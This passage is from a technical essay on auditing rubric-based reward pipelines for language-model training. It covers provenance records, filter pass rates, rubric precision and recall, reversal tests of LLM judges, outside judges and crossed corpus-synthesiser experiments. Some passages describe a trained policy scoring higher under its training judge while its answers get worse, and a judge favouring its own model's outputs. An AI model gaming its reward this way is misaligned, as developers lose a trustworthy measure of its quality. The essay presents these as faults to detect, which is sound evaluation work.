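- **Varied exploration.** The system should try a wide range of uses. This is a reasonable requirement, because if the documentation describes a feature so badly that no model tries it, the records will never reveal the problem. Gemini made this point in its grading.
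- **A stopping rule.** The system should stop editing once successive versions of the documentation are similar enough. This looks more like one team's solution. The goal also requires the documentation to keep up with changing tools, so a good system might never stop for long.

The trained model's plan for the same goal includes a program that generates and runs test calls. The model never had access to the criteria, so training must have made it more likely to include such things unprompted. Training may have improved its planning, or it may have made the model familiar with what finished papers tend to contain.

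The experts rated 84 per cent of the criteria at least 4 out of 5, meaning that a good plan would probably need them. A 3 meant a design choice or optional extra, for which a good plan might use an alternative. The remaining 16 per cent, about 1.6 criteria per rubric, were therefore optional at best. That share may be higher among criteria that the goal doesn't state, where hindsight matters most. If half of all criteria repeat the goal, as in the example, and the experts rated all of those at least 4, they rated only 68 per cent of the rest that highly. The study doesn't report the two groups separately.

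Some criteria require more than a good plan needs, as we would expect from hindsight, but the evidence doesn't show how much these criteria influenced training. It does suggest that they didn't make the plans worse overall. The experts chose between plans before seeing the criteria and were told not to change their choices afterwards.

### Reference plans that fail the rubric

Llama had access to both the paper and the criteria when it wrote each reference plan. Even so, when Claude graded these plans on the validation set, they met only 24.1 per cent of the criteria. If the criteria simply rewarded the original researchers' method, an accurate summary of that method should have scored well.

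In describing their filter, Goel and colleagues list three possible reasons for a low score: the goal is too vague, the criteria are too strict or ambiguous, or the summary is poor. They blame the summaries, from which Llama left out important details. The strict scoring must also have contributed. A plan that satisfied each of the seven guidelines 82 per cent of the time, independently, would meet about a quarter of the criteria. Claude gave GPT-5, the best model in the study, 36.7 per cent on the machine-learning test goals. The low score for the reference plans therefore does not rule out hindsight or prove that the criteria are unfair.

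The evidence is clearer that these plans did harm. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate them, its score fell from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent. The model copied the summaries' style, down to the opening word, but ignored requirements in the goal. The plans did much less harm in rubric training. The judge's prompt wrongly describes the reference plan as written by an expert, but it also states that other approaches are acceptable. Removing the plan from the prompt lowered the score slightly, from 21.7 to 20.0, so even a poor summary seems to have helped a little.

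A misreading of the paper would be harder to detect. Claude checks the goal and criteria using Llama's description of the idea, without seeing the paper, and checks whether they are faithful to the paper by grading Llama's reference plan. If Llama misread an experiment, the description, criteria and plan could all contain the same mistake and still agree with each other. The experts didn't receive the papers either, and the study reports no error rate for the extraction.

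### Claude's three jobs

Claude-4-Sonnet selected the data, guided the method's development and was part of the final jury. Its preferences could therefore have shaped the training and then raised the final scores. Several results suggest any such effect was small.

Removing Claude's filtering from the training data lowered the smaller policy's score from 29.7 to 28.8, which is within the margin of error. Claude also graded this comparison, so the drop should have been larger if the filtering had fitted the data to Claude's preferences. Excluding Claude from the judges also makes little difference. The trained machine-learning model gained 5.8 percentage points with all three judges and 5.2 with only GPT-5 and Gemini. The gain was largest under Claude's grading, at 7.0 points, which would fit a slight advantage from Claude's role in guiding development. The experts' preference for the trained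 model is the strongest reason to think most of the gain is real.

These results don't rule out a bias in the test itself. Claude also chose the test goals and criteria, and all three judges graded with them. If Claude consistently discarded one kind of criterion, such as criteria that reward a simple plan, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini could restore it. Goel and colleagues say they relied on Claude during development because experts are slow and expensive, and that the developers of a frontier model would need human experts for these steps too.

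GPT-5 also had two roles, writing plans for the comparison and judging them. On machine-learning goals, it led the next best model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 14.9 points when it was the judge, compared with 5.8 when Claude judged and 6.6 when Gemini did. The researchers say the same trends hold without GPT-5 as a judge. That is true of the ranking, but GPT-5's lead was more than twice as large under its own grades as under either of the other judges'.

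## How to audit a document-to-reward pipeline

No single test would have found every fault in the research-plan pipeline. An audit therefore needs several procedures, and each has a blind spot:

| Procedure | Bias it can detect | Bias it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of every item | None by itself, but it traces a known fault to its source | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Count kinds of item at each stage | Filters and synthesisers that favour some topics, regions, dates or passages | Favouritism within a kind |
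| Have people check single criteria | Wrong, unfair or unnecessary criteria | Missing criteria |
| Have people write rubrics unaided | Missing criteria | Omissions that people share with the model |
| Reverse the answer or the criterion | Verdicts that don't depend on the answer | Bad criteria that the judge applies correctly |
| Grade with a held-out judge | Errors of the training judge | Faults in the rubric |
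| Grade without a rubric | Qualities that the rubric neglects | Tastes that all the judges share |
| Have people compare answers | Harm that model judges overlook | False claims that the readers don't recognise |
| Swap the corpus and the synthesiser | Which of the two a trait comes from | Traits common to everything tested |

### Keep a record of every item

Suppose a trained model tells parents of babies at high risk of allergies to avoid peanuts. If the developer recorded the source of each item and the source's date, they can find the criterion that rewarded this outdated advice, the 2003 web page it came from, and every other item based on an old page about feeding babies, without searching the whole dataset.

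The record for each item should include the source document's address and date, the filter's score and decision, the exact version of the synthesiser, the prompt, and the result of every later check. The pipeline should also keep the documents and items it discards, with the reasons, because auditors need them to judge whether the filter works well.

Saving the exact text the synthesiser received also helps. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had models write rubrics for legal and financial reviews from sets of business documents. They checked the models' input and found that an average of 6.3 per cent of the source content was missing, and 19.1 per cent for one task, because some tables had dropped out. Restoring the tables on one development task raised the models' coverage of the experts' criteria from 68.4 to 76.3 per cent.

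Merging duplicate criteria can also destroy the record of which methods produced them. The same pipeline wrote criteria by five methods, then removed duplicates and kept only the label of the method that produced each criterion first. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether several methods had produced a criterion or one method had produced it repeatedly.

Auditors also need records of the judge's verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading tool that stores the random seed behind each run and requires a reason for every verdict. The reasons help a reviewer find disagreements, but the judge may make them up after deciding, so they don't prove how it reached a verdict.

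Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a general standard for this kind of record. It lists questions about how people collected, cleaned and labelled a dataset, including whether they kept the raw data. It predates model-written rubrics, so a developer has to add entries for the synthesiser, the prompts and the judge. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) is an example of a fuller release, with the generation prompts, model settings and audit scores in a versioned archive. The scores show that the labels matched the text at a rate of only 0.42, which users of the data can take into account.

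### Count each kind before and after each filter

With records in place, counting is cheap. Here is an invented set of health pages, with one item written from each page that passes the document filter:

| Stage | United States | Other countries | Share from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents collected | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| After the document filter | 48,000 | 24,000 | 33% |
| After validation | 38,400 | 12,000 | 24% |

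The document filter passes 80 per cent of American pages and 60 per cent of the others, while validation passes 80 and 50 per cent respectively. The gap is larger at validation, so that is the better place to start looking for the cause of the loss.

An unequal pass rate may be justified, since the pages from other countries might contain more errors. To find out, someone can read 50 rejected items from each group without knowing that the pipeline rejected them. If the reader would keep 30 of the foreign items and only 10 of the American ones, the validation model is probably rejecting good foreign items for a bad reason, such as an unfamiliar emergency number.

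The same kind of table works for topics, dates, and the quarter of the document that each question draws on. Positions should refer to the original file. If extraction drops one of the document's tables, the synthesiser never receives it, and counts based on the extracted text would still look complete.

Repeated wording is also easy to count. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models turn web pages into mathematics problems and looked at 10,000 outputs from each. A Qwen model began 7,619 of them with the same word, "Problem", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. A check on format alone would have favoured the Qwen model, which followed the required format more reliably, but models trained on its data performed worse.

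Counts depend on labels, which usually come from another model, so a person should check a sample of the labels. Counts also can't show what is missing from the corpus. To find those gaps, the developer needs an outside standard, such as the PubMed headings that Hsu and colleagues used for biology.

### Check criteria, then write rubrics from scratch

Some faults are visible only to someone who reads the items. If a fault affects a share *p* of the items, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one example is

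1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of items have a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951). This chance is almost the same whether the dataset has ten thousand items or a million.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. A developer can test this by planting known faults among the items. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted faults, their detection rate is 80 per cent, and the chance of catching a fault found in 1 per cent of items falls to 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, or 91 per cent. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, which would lower that chance further.

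A random sample also gives little information about rare topics. Mathematics makes up 0.9 per cent of the ARES items, so a sample of 300 would contain about three mathematics questions. A reviewer who cares about mathematics should draw a separate sample of those questions.

However large the sample, checking criteria one at a time measures only *precision*. Finding omissions requires a different measure, *recall*, and people have to write their own rubrics to calculate it:

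precision = model's criteria that people approve / all of the model's criteria

recall = people's criteria that the model's rubric covers / all of the people's criteria

The model's rubric for the nosebleed question has four criteria. A nurse who checks them will probably approve all four, which gives a precision of 100 per cent. A second nurse, who writes a rubric without seeing the model's, lists the same four criteria and adds one about blood-thinning medicine. The model's rubric covers four of these five criteria, so its recall is 80 per cent.

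The experts approved 84 per cent of the research-plan criteria, but that figure measures precision and can't show what the rubrics left out. The best method in *RubricBench* had a recall of 53.8 per cent. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which is about medical tests, similarly distinguishes faults in a single criterion, such as subjective wording, from faults in the whole rubric, such as a missing requirement.

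Checking a rubric's criteria one at a time can easily miss omissions. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 60 rubrics written by human experts and deliberately damaged them to make 720 versions. Simulated experts voted on whether each criterion was essential. Deleting criteria left the average vote steady, because the remaining criteria were as good as before. The obvious sign of damage was that the rubric was shorter, which an auditor can't notice without the original.

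Asking a strong model to find the fault is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 read 480 of the damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, and for each had to name one of eight faults or reply that there was none. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the sound rubrics as sound. A classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the planted fault 75.0 per cent of the time, but it had the undamaged rubric for comparison.

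Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. Their panel was GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles, so the finding reflects a model's assessment of human work. Human reviewers can run the same check by marking the essential criteria before they see the weights.

People writing rubrics for an audit should work from the question and must not see the model's rubric first, or they may copy its omissions. Two people should independently write a rubric for each question. If each person's rubric covers only 70 per cent of the other's criteria, a model that covers 65 per cent is doing nearly as well as a second person.

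Missing criteria can have two causes that call for different repairs: either the model never thought of them, or the pipeline threw them away. Karkehabadi and colleagues separated the two on four tasks with 58 to 73 expert criteria each. Their models wrote 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which the pipeline ranked without access to the experts' rubric. They compared this ranking with a choice made with the experts' rubric in view:

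| Criteria kept | Expert criteria covered, pipeline's ranking | Expert criteria covered, informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The models had found most of what the experts wanted, and a rubric of 60 criteria could have included all of it. The ranking favoured criteria similar to many others in the pool, so it could fill the rubric with variations on one point and leave out a requirement that appeared once. A better way of choosing criteria would help such a pipeline much more than a better synthesiser. The exact percentages are uncertain because the same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, with no human check, but the gap appeared on all four tasks.

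### Test whether verdicts depend on the answer

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge mostly ignores the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested for this problem. Four models answered medical questions from HealthBench, and Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers. The researchers then trained a classifier, which they used as a rubric-only probe, to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone.

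The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 80 and 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Plain accuracy would be misleading because one verdict was much more common than the other. For answers from a Gemma model, always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4 per cent of the time, more often than the classifier was.

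Verdicts may be predictable because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers will meet a criterion that requires an exact dose, and most will meet one that requires polite language, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. An auditor can allow for difficulty by having the classifier predict where the training judge disagrees with a better judge. If the wording of a criterion predicts those disagreements, difficulty alone is a less likely explanation.

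Bagaria and colleagues controlled for difficulty with a reversal test. For 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The last column shows what a judge that tossed a coin for each answer would do on average:

| Verdicts on the two answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the good answer, fails the bad one | 37.7% | 25% |
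| Passes both | 21.7% | 25% |
| Fails both | 22.7% | 25% |
| Fails the good answer, passes the bad one | 17.8% | 25% |

The judge did only somewhat better than random guessing. Some of the test answers may have been ambiguous, but this is still a poor result for a judge that has to reward the better of two answers.

They also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer the same. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8 per cent of answers from Gemma and 32.2 per cent of those from Llama. This result is harder to interpret because most of the unchanged verdicts were fails. An answer that never mentions aspirin rightly fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". An auditor should reverse a criterion by plain negation, so that exactly one version is true of any answer.

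Clinicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so these results are not evidence about model-written rubrics. The judge was also a small model, and larger ones may respond to the answer much more reliably. The method is more useful than the numbers because a developer can write a few hundred answer pairs and test the actual training judge on them.

The layout of the grading prompt can also change the grades. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade texts on a five-point scale and varied the order of the scores in the prompt. Each position should have received 20 per cent of the choices. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first. Across the judges, the order changed which answer scored highest for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Averaging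 over a few random orders can help and takes little extra computation. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can also change with the other criteria in the same prompt. Regrading a sample with one criterion per prompt will show how large this effect is for a given judge.

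### Test the trained model

Once training has started, the developer can grade saved versions of the policy in three ways. Each way removes one possible source of error:

| Training judge with rubric | Outside judge with the same rubric | Outside judges without a rubric | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | No change | No change or a fall | The training judge gives false credit |
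| Score rises | Score rises | Score falls | The rubric neglects something that matters |
| Score rises | Score rises | Score rises | The policy is better, or all the judges share a bias |

Mahmoud and colleagues used these comparisons to separate judge errors from rubric faults in their medical and science runs. The outside judges must have no role in training or data selection, and should come from a different model family. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that, in medical consultation, a judge from the same model family as the training judge detected the harm from training but underestimated it.

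Yang and colleagues, who trained with randomly dropped criteria, tracked both judges' scores and the number of criteria that the training judge passed but the outside judge rejected. A rise in that number is an early warning, even if the outside judge is sometimes wrong.

One outside judge may not be enough to compare two good systems. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded research assistants from Google and OpenAI with the same rubrics, Google's had a clear lead with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, but with Gemini-3-Flash the lead was small enough to be chance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes assigning judges in rotation when the budget doesn't allow every judge to grade every answer. Each judge grades an equal share, so one's general strictness cancels another's leniency, but rotation can't remove a preference that all the judges have.

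Auditors can also keep some criteria out of the training reward and use them only for testing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy improved on the usual score, and only the held-out criteria showed the damage. This works only if the held-out criteria cover different qualities from those in the reward, so holding out a random tenth of a rubric that consists of facts to mention would not help.

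Judges without a rubric can notice qualities that a rubric leaves out. In the same study, two such judges preferred the untrained model in medical consultation, one in about two-thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all. They disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. A developer should therefore run this test separately for each subject.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from different model families to rate answers from 1 to 10, without the training rubric but with a reference answer. If the synthesiser wrote the reference answer, its mistakes and omissions can still affect the ratings. Leaving out the reference answer, or having a person write it, avoids this problem.

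Human readers are the best check on tastes that the judges share. They should compare answers from the trained and untrained models in random order, without knowing which is which. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a preference of 70 per cent is convincing but 55 per cent is not. Separate questions about accuracy, clarity and simplicity are useful because an overall preference can hide a loss in one of them. Readers may like confident false statements as much as the judges do, so someone should also check the factual claims in a few dozen answers.

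### Swap the corpus and the synthesiser

These tests can reveal a bias in a trained model without revealing its source. If a policy trained on health questions too often recommends medicine before any home remedy, the corpus may be full of advice about medicine, or the synthesiser may pick out that advice wherever it appears.

A crossed experiment can separate the two. The developer has each of two synthesisers, X and Y, write items from each of two corpora, and trains a copy of the same policy on each of the four datasets. The number of items, the prompts, the filters, the judge and the length of training stay the same. All four policies then answer the same new questions, which neither synthesiser wrote. Here are invented percentages of answers that put medicine first:

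| Corpus | Synthesiser X | Synthesiser Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital leaflets | 20% | 28% |
| Health magazine | 24% | 32% |

Replacing synthesiser X with Y adds 8 points with either corpus (28 − 20 for the leaflets, 32 − 24 for the magazine), so the synthesiser effect is 8 points. Replacing the leaflets with the magazine adds 4 points with either synthesiser, so the corpus effect is 4 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the synthesiser's effects in the two corpora, 8 − 8 = 0. Most of the difference comes from the synthesiser, so it is the part to change first.

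If only the bottom right cell changes, from 32 to 44, the synthesiser effect is still 8 points with the leaflets but becomes 20 with the magazine, so the interaction is 12. Perhaps the magazine often mentions medicines in passing, and only Y turns those mentions into criteria. In that case, replacing either the magazine or Y removes most of the problem: the rate falls from 44 to 28 with the leaflets, or to 24 with synthesiser X. A developer who started from the top left cell and tested each change separately would have seen increases of 8 and 4 points, and would have had no reason to expect 44.

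Interactions are harder to measure than the separate effects. With 1,000 answers per cell in the first table, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each effect and 2.8 for the interaction. More answers reduce these errors but not the variation between training runs, so each cell needs at least two runs, and preferably more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random error, which shrinks with more items, and the effect of the chosen model or scoring method, which shrinks only with averaging over several models or methods.

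The experiment also detects only differences between X and Y. If they share a bias towards medicine, all four rates will be high and neither effect will show it. Measuring the untrained policy's rate can help reveal a shared bias. If that policy puts medicine first in 10 per cent of its answers, training on even the best of the four datasets has doubled the rate, though the judge or the training method could have caused the increase.

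*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment on an inherited trait. The team trained reward models from two base models and two sets of preference data, then used them to score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The choice of preference data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, but this took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a similar gap with a Qwen model remained even then. The study did not involve synthesisers, but it suggests adding the judge's base model as a third component to swap in an audit.

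Niklaus and colleagues provide a real example of an interaction. They trained models on an equal mixture of rewritten and original web pages, and varied the quality of both halves. The table gives average scores on 12 tests:

| Pages that a model rewrote | Mixed with good original pages | Mixed with poor original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages | 14.30 | 13.61 |
| Poor pages | 12.99 | 9.63 |

Rewriting poor pages instead of good ones lowered test scores by 1.3 points when the other half of the data was good, and by 4.0 points when it was poor. Chance changed scores by only 0.16 to 0.49 points in repeated runs, so the difference between these two drops is probably real. A larger rewriting model had no consistent advantage over a smaller one across pages of different quality. These experiments measured test scores, not bias, and the models learned to predict text instead of training on rubrics.

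Each added factor multiplies the number of configurations to test. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), which made training sentences from grammar books, crossed three factors and needed 32 configurations for each language. Crossing graders takes much less compute because it requires no training. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used a fully crossed set of models, prompts and items to separate errors that a developer can fix from errors that every setup shares.

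Developers can also run the corpus and synthesiser experiment without training a model. Both synthesisers write items from a few hundred documents in each corpus, and someone counts the criteria that reward putting medicine first. This can't show whether a trained model would display the difference more strongly or not at all, but it takes hours instead of weeks. Running one synthesiser twice can't replace comparing two different ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models.

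### An order of work for a small budget

Faults cost least to repair before training, so most of the effort should go there.

1. Switch on the records before writing any items, and save everything the pipeline discards. This costs little more than storage.
2. Run the pipeline on about 1,000 documents and count topics, regions, dates and positions at each stage. Read some of the rejected items wherever the pass rates differ widely.
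3. Have people check 300 random items, with some planted faults among them.
4. Have two experts independently write rubrics for 50 of the questions. At the $29.50 per rubric that Shah and colleagues reported for clinicians, this would cost $2,950. If money is short, it is better to reduce the number of questions than to skip this step, because none of the earlier steps measures omissions.
5. Write 200 pairs of answers that meet and violate a criterion, and try them on the training judge. Replace the judge if it often gives both answers the same verdict.
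6. Have a second synthesiser write items from the same trial documents, and compare what the two sets of rubrics reward.
7. During training, have an outside judge grade saved versions of the policy, with and without the rubric. Before release, have people compare 100 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained models.
8. Run the full crossed experiment only if the trained model has a harmful trait and the cheaper comparison in step 6 can't explain it. With two runs per cell, it requires eight training runs, though a smaller policy can stand in for the real one.
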